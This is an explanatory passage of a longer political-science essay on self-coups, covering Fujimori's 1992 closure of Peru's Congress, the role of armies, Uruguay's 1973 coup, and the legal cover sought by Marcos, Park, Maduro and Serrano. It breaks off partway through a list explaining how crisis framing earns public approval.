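The 75% figure appeared between Apoyo's first two results on Congress and fits with both. The 85% figure combines closing Congress with restructuring the courts, which was clearly more popular, so it may be a blend of the two answers. The best single figure for closing Congress is 80%, from the national survey. The lower result two days after the event probably reflects the date or the wording. Lima is an unlikely reason, because Fujimori's approval was slightly higher there than nationwide.

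With soldiers in newsrooms and politicians under arrest, some people may have given pollsters a safe answer. But fear probably does not explain most of the result, because a third of Lima respondents called the regime dictatorial. Congress was also unpopular before April. In Apoyo's December 1991 survey in Lima, 67% said that Congress was doing a bad job against the insurgency, and the same share said so of the courts. Many people had found Fujimori's attacks on both institutions partly true.

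The self-coup raised Fujimori's approval in Lima from 53% in March to 81% in April. Pérez Crespo reports Kenney's explanation that people saw no conflict between preferring democracy and supporting an emergency measure that might strengthen it in the long run. Pérez Crespo instead thinks that many Peruvians had accepted a different idea of democracy, in which a leader speaks directly for the people and does not need a parliament. But *The Permanent Coup* notes that most Peruvians who supported closing Congress also wanted elections and a new congress, which fits Kenney's explanation better.

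Support for the self-coup did not extend to everything that followed. Fujimori's approval rating stayed above 60% until mid-1993, but only 52% voted for his constitution that October.

### How the regime ended

Fujimori had promised not to use the self-coup to arrange his own re-election. He ran anyway in 1995 and won 64% of the vote. His majority in Congress then reinterpreted the constitution so that he could run a third time, and when the Constitutional Tribunal objected in 1997, Congress removed members of the tribunal.

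Fujimori began a third term in July 2000 amid violent protests. In September a leaked videotape showed Montesinos bribing a congressman. Montesinos fled the country, leaving behind a cache of recordings that showed other crimes by people in the government. On 19 November, Fujimori sent his resignation from a hotel in Tokyo, and Congress responded by declaring him morally unfit for office. Peruvian courts later tried and imprisoned him.

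Fujimori's self-coup succeeded, although he later fell from power. A month after 5 April 1992 he was still president, Congress was still closed and the courts were in no position to reverse the coup. A stricter test of whether he kept what he gained would give almost the same answer. Foreign pressure forced him to abandon his plan to rule without a legislature, but he got a weaker Congress, the decrees he wanted and the right to run again. He held power for more than eight and a half years after the coup, and a bribery scandal ended his rule rather than a revival of the bodies he had closed. Peru kept his constitution after he left.

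## What armies do when a president breaks the constitution

Fujimori secured the army's support before he closed Peru's Congress, and nobody else could stop him. A leader who wants to shut a parliament by force almost always needs soldiers, but their support does not guarantee success, and officers who help a president may later remove him. The evidence therefore does not fully support the argument by Pion-Berlin and colleagues that self-coups succeed when the armed forces back them and fail when they do not.

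### The claim and its nine cases

The political scientist Gretchen Helmke treats self-coups as a contest between branches of government. In her account, a president weighs the risk that the courts will rule against him or the legislature will impeach him, and he loses if either does. Pion-Berlin and colleagues object that she leaves out the army, which can side with the president and stop judges and legislators from enforcing their decisions.

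To test this, they compared the nine self-coups in the Cline Center's data that happened in countries with at least minimal democracy. The first three columns below follow their coding, and the last adds other facts relevant to the result.

| Case | Army's role | Result | Other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan 1958 | Supported the president | Success | The army's commander forced the president out within three weeks |
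| Uruguay 1973 | Supported the president | Success | The army already dominated the government |
| Peru 1992 | Supported the president | Success | The president had chosen the commanders |
| Guatemala 1993 | Refused | Failure | The Constitutional Court ruled against the president |
| Indonesia 2001 | Refused | Failure | Parliament had already begun impeachment |
| Ecuador 2005 | Withdrew its support | Failure | Congress had voted to remove the president |
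| The Gambia 2016–17 | Refused | Failure | West African states sent troops |
| El Salvador 2020 | Supported the president | Brief success, then failure | The Supreme Court ruled against the president |
| United States 2021 | Refused | Failure | Congress resumed the count the same evening |

Three of the four leaders who had the army's support succeeded, and all five whose armies refused or withdrew support failed. If support made no difference, all three successes would fall among the four supported leaders by chance about one time in 21. Nine cases are limited evidence, but they fit what Pion-Berlin and colleagues argue.

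El Salvador shows that military support is not enough, since Bukele had soldiers with him and still backed down. Pakistan is a weak example of success because, although parliament remained closed, President Iskander Mirza did not stay in power for the month that this reference's test requires. He abrogated the constitution and declared martial law on 7 October 1958, and General Ayub Khan, whom he had put in charge of martial law, forced him out on 27 October.

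### How far the claim holds

The claim is partly true by definition. Pion-Berlin and colleagues count only coercive acts as self-coups, so an attempt without soldiers or police starts out lacking a means of coercion. But the definition alone doesn't make the claim true, because an army can back a leader who still loses, as in El Salvador, and a leader can look for force elsewhere, as Trump did if he planned the storming of the Capitol.

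A bigger problem is that researchers judge the army's role after they know how the attempt ended. In Ecuador, by Pion-Berlin and colleagues' own account, the army abandoned President Lucio Gutiérrez only after Congress had voted to depose him and he had refused to leave. Soldiers then escorted him out of the palace. This account fairly describes how the crisis ended, but readers can infer little from it about what the army would have done if Congress had not voted.

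In all six failures some other body also resisted, so the nine cases cannot show that the army's refusal was enough on its own. The best evidence that the army's choice decides the outcome is the comparison with Peru and Uruguay, where leaders won with the army behind them even though Peruvian legislators named a rival president and Uruguayan unions called a general strike. El Salvador is the exception, because Bukele backed down despite having the army's support, but he only wanted a loan approved and gave up little by retreating.

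The nine cases also leave out most successful self-coups. Six of the nine failed, but most of the attempts by elected leaders that Chin and Wright count succeeded, and more than 30 of those successes are not among the nine. Many of the attempts on their list were attacks on elections or opposition parties, for which a leader may need prosecutors, police and election officials more than soldiers. In some of the omitted successes, the army may only have had to stay out of the way. The claim is therefore much safer for closures of parliament than for self-coups in general.

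### Perpetrators, accomplices, bystanders and custodians

Croissant and Kuehn (2024), in *Autocratization and the Military*, distinguish four roles an army can play when a democracy is being dismantled. A perpetrator dismantles it by staging a coup. An accomplice actively helps a civilian leader do it, a bystander lets him, and a custodian resists. They find all four in Latin America, Asia, Africa and the Middle East since 1991. Soldiers often stand by, and their resistance has only rarely helped to stop a leader.

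When an army stays out of a self-coup, the effect depends on which side needs its help. A president who needs soldiers to clear the parliament building is in trouble if they stay in barracks. But if a friendly court has already stripped parliament of its powers, the opposition needs the army's help, and the army in effect helps the president by doing nothing.

Military delay can hinder or help a self-coup, depending on whether the troops are sent to carry it out or to stop it. In South Korea in December 2024, some soldiers refused orders or stalled while others obeyed, and the late deployment gave 190 lawmakers time to get into the Assembly and vote, according to *The 2024 Self-Coup in South Korea* (2025), from the German Institute for Global and Area Studies (GIGA). In Washington on 6 January 2021, a delay in sending the National Guard helped the crowd, because the Guard's arrival would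 end the attack. Pion-Berlin and colleagues blame Trump for that delay.

Obeying orders slowly is safer for an officer than openly refusing them, because it is hard to prove that the delay was deliberate. But delay stops a self-coup only if someone else uses the time to act against it. In 2024, South Korean lawmakers had the legal power to end martial law and could reach the chamber to use it. Peruvian legislators in 1992 had neither that power nor access to their chamber.

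Partial compliance also makes the main claim harder to test. Researchers who code the Korean army as supportive, because elite units did deploy, will count the case as another self-coup that failed despite military backing, while those who code it as refusing will count it as further support for the claim. The GIGA paper leans towards the first reading. It credits the failure to opposition parties and civil society, and suggests that a less amateurish attempt might have worked.

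An army can also change roles during a crisis. In a small pilot study, *Dynamic Pathways of Military Behaviour Within Episodes of Democratic Backsliding*, Wintergerst and Cohausz report that several armies became more involved, became less involved or moved back and forth. Better figures may come from GIGA's *Militaries and Democratic Backsliding Since the End of the Cold War*, a project that runs until 2028 and will classify the army's role in all 54 episodes of democratic decline since 1991.

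Commanders can refuse before anyone gives an order. On 1 June 2020 General Mark Milley, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, walked with President Trump through a square near the White House from which officers had just cleared peaceful protesters. Milley later apologised publicly for being there, without telling the White House first. In a speech that November, he said that soldiers do not swear an oath to a king or a dictator. On 12 January 2021 the Joint Chiefs stated in writing that Biden would take office. Pion-Berlin and colleagues classify this as refusal, although Trump never directly ordered the army to help him.

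### Which armies obey

In *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups* (2024), the political scientist Sharan Grewal argues that powerful, politicised armies tend to stage coups themselves, while weaker and apolitical ones tend to help presidents stage theirs. A president can win over a neglected army by offering it relatively little, and officers who have learned to keep out of politics may see refusing an order as a political act.

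Grewal's main example is Tunisia, where President Kais Saied froze parliament in July 2021 and the army closed the building. Before then, Saied had made a military doctor health minister, put the army in charge of the Covid-19 response and promoted senior officers to ranks that officers had rarely reached. One general told Grewal that calling the order unconstitutional "would have been intervention into the political arena". *A Paradox of Professionalism*, based on interviews with Tunisian officers in 2021–22, adds that, because of the old dictatorship, the army was led by men from outside the elite, who sympathised with Saied's promise to clean up a corrupt system.

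Brookings' *When do militaries undermine democratization?* summarises Grewal's figures from 80 transitions to democracy between 1950 and 2010. He measures an army's power by the share of the budget that the previous dictator spent on it. Where the share was above 30%, the new democracy had a 40% chance of falling to a coup within ten years, compared with under 10% where the army was most neglected. But takeovers by elected leaders were about three times as likely with neglected armies as with powerful ones.

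Coups could explain only a small part of that threefold gap. A democracy that has fallen to a coup cannot then fall to its own president, so coups leave fewer years in which a president could take over. If coups came at a steady rate, they would remove about 22% of the democratic years in countries with powerful armies and 5% in countries with neglected ones. That alone would make takeovers only about 1.2 times as likely with neglected armies.

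The figures are also limited because they include slow incumbent takeovers, in which soldiers may do very little, and count how often takeovers happen rather than whether the army obeyed. Grewal's *Explaining Military Behavior During Self-Coups* examines whether armies obey, using a new dataset of their behaviour during self-coups. His theory fits Guatemala, Indonesia and Brazil, where politicised armies refused. It fits Peru less well, because the army there had governed the country from 1968 to 1980 and still obeyed Fujimori. The Peruvian army's poor pay, however, is consistent with Grewal's point about neglect.

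Tunisian and American officers disagreed about what professionalism required. The Tunisian general thought that a professional obeys the president. The American Joint Chiefs wrote that disrupting the constitutional process was against the law, which meant that a professional had to refuse. A common view among scholars of the US military is that civilians have "a right to be wrong", because voters can punish them at the next election. Pion-Berlin and colleagues reply that civilians can do great damage before then, and that officers may therefore refuse orders that undermine democratic safeguards. Their reply is strongest when the president is attacking the election itself, since voters then lose the means to punish him.

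Grewal suggests that defence ministries employ independent lawyers and that armies and parliaments be able to refer doubtful orders to a court. Officers would then not have to judge every order themselves, and a refusal would rest on a judge's decision. This would help most when an order comes with some warning. Soldiers ordered at night to move within the hour would need a ruling almost at once, from a court the president did not control.

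### Whether officers follow the likely winner

Officers may back a president because they expect him to win. Their support would then partly reflect his chances of success as well as improve them. Few commanders want to be on the losing side of an illegal act, so each one's choice depends on what he thinks the others will do. The same army could unite behind a president or against him, depending on which commanders take a side first.

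*Supporters or Bystanders?*, a Kellogg Institute study of Latin America, argues that officers weigh the harm to their institution and their own interests when deciding how to respond to a leader's efforts to gather power. It also argues that presidents who try to secure the officer corps by putting it under their personal control can provoke resistance.

Ecuador fits the idea that armies follow winners, since soldiers moved against Gutiérrez only after Congress had. Peru fits it less well, because the head of the Joint Command sided with Fujimori about three months before the self-coup. Tunisian officers said they acted out of duty, but they had helped close parliament and so had reasons to prefer that explanation. Even if soldiers join a leader only because they expect him to win, he still needs their support and has to convince them that he will win, which gives his opponents a chance to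 convince them otherwise. The Uruguayan navy changed sides in this way within a few days in February 1973.

### Uruguay: how the army took over from the president who used it

Juan María Bordaberry of the Colorado Party became president of Uruguay on 1 March 1972, when the state was at war with the Tupamaros, a Marxist urban guerrilla movement. Sharnak writes in *The "unofficial" coup in Uruguay* that the police and armed forces had virtually defeated them by the end of that year. But the army stayed in politics. The best-known example of its growing interference, according to Leaniz (2023), was the arrest of Jorge Batlle, a Colorado leader, in October 1972.

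The crisis came in February 1973, after Senator Amílcar Vasconcellos publicly warned that the military was moving to take power. Bordaberry appointed a retired general, Antonio Francese, as defence minister, and the army and air force commanders refused to accept him. On 9 and 10 February they issued two communiqués proposing a programme of political, social and economic measures, according to Country Studies' *The New Situation, 1973-80*.

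The navy at first stayed loyal to President Bordaberry. On 9 February the rebel commanders broadcast an appeal to sailors to abandon their leaders, reproduced in *Las principales radios conectadas en cadena* (1973). The naval command at the Cerro, a hill on Montevideo's bay, then broke with the navy's commander, Rear Admiral Juan José Zorrilla. Its officers declared that they would hold their ground and fire only in self-defence, according to *La Armada comparte el comunicado No4* (1973). The two sides then agreed to a non-aggression pact, Zorrilla resigned and the navy got a new commander, as documents in Cuadernos de Marcha's *7 días que conmovieron al Uruguay* (1973) show. This left Bordaberry with no branch of the armed forces to defend him.

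The commanders also visited Vice President Jorge Sapelli. He told them that he would not conspire against President Bordaberry but would try to take over if Bordaberry resigned voluntarily, according to *Crónica íntima del golpe uruguayo* (1973). According to the same account, the commanders had not decided to replace Bordaberry and wanted any solution to look legitimate.

The commanders kept Bordaberry as president on their terms. On 12 February (Sharnak says 13) he went to the Boiso Lanza air base and accepted their demands. The pact gave the armed forces an advisory role and a part in political decisions. According to *Boiso–Lanza Pact (1973)*, they exercised this role through a joint chiefs of staff and a new National Security Council, which Bordaberry created by decree on 23 February. Nine ministers kept their posts, but Francese lost his. Country Studies calls the pact a quasi-coup.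 Two months later the US embassy told Washington, in *Telegram 1176 From the Embassy in Uruguay to the Department of State* (1973), that the military's leaders had a central role in the government and held the initiative.

Parliament was still open, and the officers soon saw it as an obstacle. *Crónica íntima del golpe uruguayo* reports that one military document accused politicians of delaying the pact's goals and attacked parties' loans and legislators' pensions. In late April Bordaberry asked the Senate to lift the immunity of Enrique Erro, a left-wing senator whom the military accused of links to the Tupamaros, but Parliament refused to give him up.

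At five in the morning on 27 June 1973, Uruguay's radio stations began to play military marches and folk music. Twenty minutes later, President Bordaberry announced the decree dissolving both chambers of parliament, according to Bieda in *Entre el cuartel y el palacio*. His official reason was the fight against the Tupamaro guerrillas, whom the army had already beaten.

Within hours the main union federation, the CNT, called a general strike. Workers occupied factories across the country, and many ports, banks and shops closed. The government banned the CNT and, on 4 July, allowed employers to dismiss anyone who stayed out. The strike ended after about two weeks. It could not split the armed forces, because the officers who might have taken parliament's side had lost in February.

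It is debatable whether Uruguay's 1973 coup was a self-coup. Pion-Berlin and colleagues say that soldiers may support a self-coup but never initiate one, and they list Uruguay as a case in which the army was "supportive", which understates its part. The historian Gonzalo Varela called his book on the months from February to June *The Longest Coup*. Prego (1988), in *Reportaje a un golpe de estado*, judged President Bordaberry a sad puppet whom the military used. On that view, the army itself carried out the coup, with a president who was willing to sign the decree.

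Bordaberry was not merely a puppet, since he fell out with the generals over plans of his own. He also had civilian support. Rey (2023), in *Pacheco y el pachequismo*, finds that some politicians around Bordaberry's predecessor, Jorge Pacheco Areco, helped to install the dictatorship. Most likely, Bordaberry and the officers both wanted parliament gone and each thought the other useful, since he had the legal authority that the commanders had been so careful about in February and they had the troops.

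The partnership ended in 1976. Bordaberry wanted to abolish the political parties for good and create a corporate state, in which organised interests such as employers and professions would hold the seats. The generals did not want to be responsible for abolishing the traditional parties. On 12 June they removed him and made Alberto Demicheli, the head of the appointed council that had replaced parliament, interim president. The dictatorship lasted until 1 March 1985, so Bordaberry led it for only a quarter of its duration. A Uruguayan court later convicted him for his part in it.

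Fujimori and Bordaberry both closed a legislature with the army's help, but Fujimori had picked his commanders first. Bordaberry had tried to impose a defence minister on his commanders and failed. Closing parliament then removed the only other institution with a reason to limit the generals' power. In February 1973 the generals had felt they had to ask the vice president whether he would take over. When they removed Bordaberry in 1976, there was no vice president and no elected legislature to object. If he had kept to the constitution and the generals had left him alone, his elected term would have run until 1 March 1977, more than eight months longer than he lasted as a dictator.

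## Emergency laws, referendums and courts as legal cover

Most leaders who break the constitution try to look lawful. They cite an emergency clause, hold a vote or get a court ruling, and many do all three in turn. In Uruguay, the generals controlled every branch of the armed forces by February 1973, but they still wanted President Bordaberry's signature.

Legal cover matters because a self-coup needs many people to keep doing their jobs. A clerk who pays an appointed council, or a judge who applies a decree, takes a personal risk if the order is plainly illegal. A legal clause or court ruling gives them a defense if they are later tried. It also gives foreign governments that want to continue aid an excuse to do so. Legal cover can work without fully convincing anyone, as long as it makes refusing look riskier than complying.

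Ferdinand Marcos, president of the Philippines from 1965, adjusted his legal arguments to his listeners. The Philippine journal Kasarinlan has published pages of his diary, and its editors' introduction to *Marcos Diary Entry, 19 December 1972* (2013) describes him as acting the ruthless commander with soldiers and usually the strict constitutionalist with judges. But on 24 September 1972, the day after he announced martial law, he told four Supreme Court justices that he would declare a revolutionary government and ignore the Court if he had to. According to *Marcos Diary Entry, 24 September 1972* (2013), the justices "insisted that we retain a color of constitutionality". The editors suspect that he was bluffing. If so, an empty threat was enough to show him that the justices wanted legal appearances at least as much as he did.

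### Marcos and the emergency clause

The Philippine constitution of 1935 let the president impose martial law if public safety required it during an invasion, insurrection or rebellion, or when one was imminent. It did not let him close Congress or make laws by himself. It also limited presidents to two consecutive terms, and Ferdinand Marcos's second would end in December 1973.

Ferdinand Marcos prepared the legal basis for martial law early. In December 1969 he asked his justice secretary, Juan Ponce Enrile, for a confidential study of his powers as commander-in-chief, according to the Martial Law Chronicles Project's *The anniversary of the declaration of martial law is on September 23*. Enrile delivered the only copy by the end of January 1970, and a week later Marcos told him to draft the documents for martial law.

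On the evening of 22 September 1972, gunmen fired on the convoy of Enrile, who was by then defence secretary. Marcos wrote in his diary that the attack made martial law necessary. Enrile said in 1986 that it had been staged, but later retracted this. Soldiers arrested Senator Benigno Aquino at midnight, and by four in the morning they were holding about 100 of the 400 people on their list. Marcos's press secretary did not read out Proclamation 1081, which imposed martial law, until three that afternoon. Marcos liked dates divisible by seven, and the document was dated 21 September, but accounts of when he signed it range from the 17th to the 23rd.

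Marcos justified martial law by citing a conspiracy to overthrow the state. There was a communist insurgency, so the constitution's martial law clause gave the arrests at least some basis. But it gave him no basis for taking over legislative and judicial powers or barring the courts from hearing challenges to his own acts, both of which he had done by 24 September 1972.

He had also announced that the 1935 constitution remained in force. Under that constitution Congress would meet again on 22 January 1973, so the emergency clause had given him only four months. To keep Congress shut after that, he needed a different constitution.

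### The citizens' assemblies

A constitutional convention elected in 1970 finished its draft at the end of November 1972, and Marcos called a plebiscite on it for 15 January. Opponents argued before the Supreme Court that only Congress could call or fund a plebiscite, and that nobody could vote freely under martial law. Marcos relaxed the restrictions on debate in mid-December and then postponed the vote. The justices put off their decision, partly because Congress was about to meet and could settle the matter itself, but the delay ended up hurting both institutions.

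Six justices advised Marcos on how to get the constitution ratified, and one of their suggestions was to let Congress do it. In *Marcos Diary Entry, 20 December 1972* (2013), he objected that calling Congress into session would amount to admitting that his decrees rested on weak ground.

On 31 December 1972 Ferdinand Marcos created "citizens' assemblies", neighbourhood meetings open to anyone aged 15 or over, although the voting age was 21. According to the Philippine Supreme Court's *Josue Javellana v. The Executive Secretary* (1973), newspapers printed four questions for the assemblies on 5 January, including how soon people would like the plebiscite. On 11 January, the second day of voting, they printed six more. Two of these asked whether people approved of the new constitution and whether they still wanted a plebiscite.

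The new questions came with suggested answers. One was that the assemblies' vote should count as the plebiscite, so that a yes vote would ratify the constitution. Justices Querube Makalintal and Fred Ruiz Castro found it strange that nobody had suggested treating a no vote as a rejection.

People voted mostly by a show of hands, and the Commission on Elections took no part. The governor of Bataan, a province near Manila, reported that he had called off all the meetings on 10 January because the questions had changed, and had to revise his instructions again the next day. Chief Justice Roberto Concepcion wrote that several members of the Court, all registered voters, never received notice of a meeting where they lived. Officially, 95% of voters approved the constitution, with 14,976,561 in favor and 743,869 against.

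On 17 January the Court was hearing a request to stop officials from collecting and announcing these results. At noon the justice secretary handed Concepcion a proclamation that Marcos had signed that morning, declaring the constitution ratified. Concepcion read it aloud in the courtroom. On 22 January the justices dismissed the plebiscite cases, most of them because the question had become moot. Congress was due to open the same day, but senators who came to the building found their hall closed and the military in control.

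### Javellana

Josue Javellana, a voter, sued within three days of the proclamation, and senators and others then filed their own cases. The Court ruled on all of them on 31 March 1973. Its decision is an unusually clear example of judges finding an act illegal and letting it stand.

Six of the ten justices who took part found that the citizens' assemblies had not validly ratified the constitution, but six also voted to dismiss the petitions. Makalintal and Castro were in both majorities. They said that validity was a simple matter of reading the law, and that the assemblies plainly failed. But they thought that whether the new constitution had taken effect was a political question. They wrote that if a government has won power by force, "no judicial dictum can prevail against it", and they saw no difference where people had given way without a fight.

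Concepcion rejected the idea that anyone had freely accepted the new order. He argued that civil servants who obeyed the president under martial law were only following orders. He also asked why the government had needed to padlock the Congress building if its members agreed with the new constitution.

Makalintal and Castro had a point about force, since Marcos controlled the army and could have ignored an order to reopen Congress. But the Court went further than their reasoning required. Only four of the ten justices would say that the new constitution was in force, yet the resolution ended by stating that there was "no further judicial obstacle" to treating it so. The justices could have found the ratification invalid, admitted that they could not enforce the finding, and stopped there. Marcos could use the extra sentence, and his 1981 proclamation formally ending martial law quoted it.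 The Philippine Supreme Court also quoted it that year when it declared that the time for challenging the constitution had passed.

Marcos's diary suggests that he pressed the justices privately. The new constitution let him replace them, and in *Marcos Diary Entry, 23 December 1972* (2013) he complains that all they had wanted was his promise not to. A month later, according to *Marcos Diary Entry, 27 January 1973* (2013), most of them favoured dismissing the petitions but wanted to be sure of their jobs. He thought the Court needed careful handling because his opponents might rally around it. Two days later, with the cases still pending, he had the justices to dinner without Concepcion, who was in hospital, and brought up the country's need for unquestioned leadership. According to *Marcos Diary Entry, 29 January 1973* (2013), Castro replied, "I get the message, Mr. President."

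This is Marcos's version, and he had reasons to portray the justices as weak. Makalintal and Castro each later became chief justice, but so did Enrique Fernando, who had dissented, so their promotions are weak evidence for Marcos's account. The diary does show that Marcos thought their votes were worth considerable effort, even though he had arrested his main rivals four months earlier and had the army behind him.

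### Votes after the fact

South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, moved faster than Marcos and did less to get the courts' approval. A 1969 constitutional amendment had let him win a third term in 1971. He could not lawfully amend the constitution again because that required two-thirds of the National Assembly, and the opposition had won well over a third of the seats. In December 1971 he proclaimed a national emergency and pushed a law through the Assembly that gave him sweeping control of the economy and the press.

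On 17 October 1972 South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, imposed martial law, dissolved the National Assembly and suspended parts of the constitution. The constitution gave him no power to dissolve the Assembly. It required him to lift martial law if the Assembly asked, a kind of rule that would matter again in 2024, but with the Assembly dissolved, no one could ask. An Emergency Cabinet Council took over as the legislature. On 23 October it passed a special referendum law that banned campaigning, according to the National Election Commission's *The 3rd National Referendum*.

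Park called the new constitution *Yusin*, meaning "restoration" or "revitalization". The National Election Commission's *The 8th Presidential Election* gives the official result of the 21 November referendum as 91.5% in favour. The Korea Times (2024) calls the vote "almost certainly rigged". According to Country Studies' *The Military in Politics*, the new rules let Park succeed himself indefinitely, appoint a third of the Assembly and use emergency powers at will. Courts could not review his emergency measures. An electoral college replaced direct presidential elections and in December gave Park 2,357 of 2,359 votes.

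After the referendum, Park removed the nine Supreme Court judges who in 1971 had struck down a law limiting soldiers' claims against the state. The new constitution allowed this because it required the president to appoint the court's judges again.

The vote therefore gave Park's seizure of power a legal basis, so officials who obeyed him after November 1972 were, at least on paper, obeying the constitution. The table compares five such votes, using the official percentages.

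| Country | Date of vote | Time since the self-coup | Yes vote | Could opponents campaign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | November 1972 | 5 weeks | 91.5% | No |
| Philippines | January 1973 | 16 weeks | 95% | No, the government had withdrawn permission |
| Uruguay | November 1980 | 7 years | About 43%, rejected | To a limited extent |
| Peru | October 1993 | Nearly 19 months | 52% | Yes |
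| Russia | December 1993 | 12 weeks | About 58% | To a limited extent |

Five votes are too few to establish a rule, but the leaders who silenced their opponents got more than 90% and the others got far less. A high yes vote under martial law mainly reflects repression. Uruguay's rulers, who had replaced Bordaberry with presidents of their own choosing, let their opponents argue against a new constitution on television in 1980 and lost. They stayed in power for four more years, but the defeat denied them a constitution of their own, and they had to negotiate their exit.

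Russian President Boris Yeltsin dissolved a hostile parliament in September 1993. Cameron, whose definition of a self-coup includes a ratifying vote, counts this as one. President Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus started with the vote, calling a referendum in November 1996 on measures to extend his term to 2001 and let him appoint half of the constitutional court. Parliament tried to impeach him. The official result was 70.5% in favour, and the legislators who accepted it received seats in a new assembly, which gave them a personal reason to treat the vote as valid.

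### Venezuela, 2017

In Venezuela the Supreme Tribunal acted first, and President Nicolás Maduro never had to sign a decree closing the legislature.

The opposition won 112 of the 167 seats in Venezuela's National Assembly in December 2015, exactly the number needed for a two-thirds majority. Before leaving, the old pro-government majority appointed 13 new judges to the Supreme Tribunal. The tribunal then suspended the election of deputies from the state of Amazonas over alleged vote-buying. The Assembly seated three of the opposition's deputies anyway, so the judges declared it in contempt and treated everything it did as void.

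On 28 March 2017, in ruling 155, the tribunal's constitutional chamber held that deputies had no parliamentary immunity while the contempt lasted. It also told Maduro to take whatever measures he thought necessary, including military and criminal ones, to prevent unrest. Ruling 156, a day later, concerned oil joint ventures between the state and private companies, which by law needed the Assembly's approval. The judges let the government proceed without it and added that the chamber, or a body it chose, would exercise the Assembly's powers until the contempt ended.

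Attorney General Luisa Ortega Díaz, until then loyal to the government, said on live state television on 31 March that the rulings broke the constitutional order. Maduro convened his National Defence Council that night, and the council urged the tribunal to reconsider. On 1 April the judges deleted the passages on immunity, Maduro's special measures and taking over the Assembly's powers, but left the contempt finding in place.

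It is still unclear whether Maduro asked for the rulings, but he clearly had a say in withdrawing them. The court rewrote two judgments within hours of a request from the president's council, so it is very unlikely that it was acting independently. If Maduro did not order the rulings, the judges probably believed that he would welcome them.

The attempt failed as a self-coup, although it passes the month-long test of success because Maduro still ruled and the Assembly was still powerless at the end of April. The Assembly had already been powerless since 2016, but the March rulings added an open transfer of its powers, which lasted only three days.

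Within five months, Maduro achieved the transfer of legislative power by another route. On 1 May he called for a constituent assembly, a body with power to rewrite the constitution. The constitution let him propose one, but his opponents argued that only voters could summon it, as they had in 1999. The tribunal ruled that he needed no referendum. The opposition boycotted the election on 30 July. The government claimed that more than eight million people had voted, but Smartmatic, which supplied the voting machines, said the true figure was at least a million lower. The new assembly dismissed Ortega at its first working session, and on 18 August it took over the power to legislate. It never produced a constitution. The old National Assembly kept meeting, and its speaker, Juan Guaidó, claimed the presidency in 2019.

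Venezuela's self-coup failed, but the incumbent takeover it was part of succeeded. The rulings failed because the judges openly declared what they had been doing piecemeal for more than a year. Many officials could tolerate the tribunal voiding one law after another, but when it declared itself the legislature, people like Ortega had to take a position. Maduro then replaced the rulings with better legal cover that included an election.

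### Guatemala, 1993

President Jorge Serrano of Guatemala, like Fujimori, had no majority in Congress. Cameron writes that he used discretionary spending to win deputies over, until they learned to threaten him with impeachment and demand more. On 25 May 1993 he copied Fujimori, closing Congress, suspending parts of the constitution and calling new elections. His decree also dissolved the Supreme Court and the Constitutional Court.

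The Constitutional Court's judges met that same day anyway and, without waiting for anyone to sue, ruled that the decree was void. Army commanders at first went along with Serrano despite the ruling. But the electoral board refused to organise the elections he needed to make the closure look legitimate. Business groups, unions and others joined against him, and foreign governments applied pressure.

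On 31 May the court ordered the defence and interior ministries to help enforce its ruling. By then the army was divided and looking for a way out, and its leaders accepted the order. Serrano left the country the next day. Vice President Gustavo Espina tried to succeed him, but the court barred him because he had taken part in the self-coup. Congress reconvened and chose Ramiro de León Carpio, the human rights ombudsman, as president.

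The ruling did not stop Serrano by itself, and soldiers ignored it for six days. But it made clear that refusing to cooperate with him was lawful, and it let the commanders abandon him by obeying a court, which looked much better than overthrowing a president.

### Why one court helped and another resisted

The usual explanation for why courts support self-coups is that the leader or his party appointed the judges, and it holds up fairly well. Marcos had appointed eight of the 11 justices by 1972, according to Daily Tribune's *Martial law* (2025), and Maduro's party had filled the Venezuelan tribunal shortly before it needed the court's support. In Guatemala, by contrast, the Supreme Court, Congress, the president with his cabinet, the state university and the bar association each choose one of the Constitutional Court's five full members, so a president who wants a majority has to win over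 institutions that he doesn't control.

Who appointed each justice doesn't explain how they voted in Javellana. Marcos had appointed two of the four dissenters, Fernando and Claudio Teehankee, while an earlier president had appointed Makalintal, who voted to dismiss.

Judges' incentives explain more of the difference between the Philippine and Guatemalan courts. The Philippine justices still had jobs to lose, and Marcos kept them uncertain for months about whether they would keep them. Serrano had already abolished the Guatemalan court, so its judges could save their positions only if he failed. A leader who abolishes a court gives up the chance to bargain with its judges and can turn cautious ones into opponents.

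Fujimori, like Serrano, dismissed his country's constitutional judges, but he succeeded. He had secured his commanders first, which Serrano had not. The Philippine justices Makalintal and Castro raised the same problem of enforcement when they asked who would carry out an order against Marcos. A court's decision to resist therefore depends partly on whether its judges expect anyone to act on the ruling. By the time the Philippine justices decided, more than six months after the arrests, Marcos's opponents were in jail and the government was running under the new constitution. The Guatemalan judges ruled within hours, before officials had got used to obeying Serrano's decree.

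Cameron (1998), in *Latin-American Autogolpes*, puts more weight on fear of insurgency. Peru and Guatemala had similar presidents in similar deadlocks, but the Shining Path was a serious threat in 1992, whereas Guatemala's guerrillas were all but defeated. Cameron argues that the lower threat left the public less willing to excuse Serrano, the army less united and foreign governments quicker to react. The lower threat probably contributed to Serrano's failure, but a serious threat can't be necessary for success, because Uruguay's guerrillas were also beaten before Bordaberry closed parliament, and his army stayed united. The lower threat also doesn't explain why Guatemala's judges ruled against Serrano before they could know how the public or the army would react.

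A court can also help a leader without meaning to. Kazakhstan's Constitutional Court annulled the 1994 parliamentary election because of irregularities. President Nursultan Nazarbayev, whom parliament had frustrated, accepted the ruling, held a referendum that extended his term to 2001 and introduced a constitution that gave him more power. Cameron doesn't say whether he had influenced the judges. Even if the ruling was honest, it left the country without a legislature and did not require him to hold a prompt election.

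Emergency clauses are easier to fix than courts, but wording alone is not enough. Tunisia's Article 80 required parliament to stay in session, yet President Saied froze parliament when he invoked the article in 2021. The 1987 Philippine constitution tries to ensure that Congress and the Supreme Court can act if the president declares martial law. The president must report to Congress within 48 hours of the declaration. If Congress is not sitting, it must convene within 24 hours without needing to be called, and a majority of all its members can revoke the declaration. Any citizen can ask the Supreme Court to review the factual basis for the declaration. Martial law no longer suspends the constitution or replaces the legislature.

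These rules address almost every one of Marcos's moves, but the Court has 30 days to decide, and Marcos took 17 days to create the citizens' assemblies, count their votes and proclaim a constitution.

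## Public approval and the claim of crisis

Fujimori made little effort to look lawful, but about 80% of Peruvians approved when he closed Congress. He had told them that an emergency left him no choice. Crisis framing is a leader's public claim that an emergency makes the seizure of power necessary. The usual explanation of why it works has four steps:

1. A crisis discredits parliament.
2. The leader blames parliament for the crisis.
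3. People accept the closure of parliament, or even welcome it.
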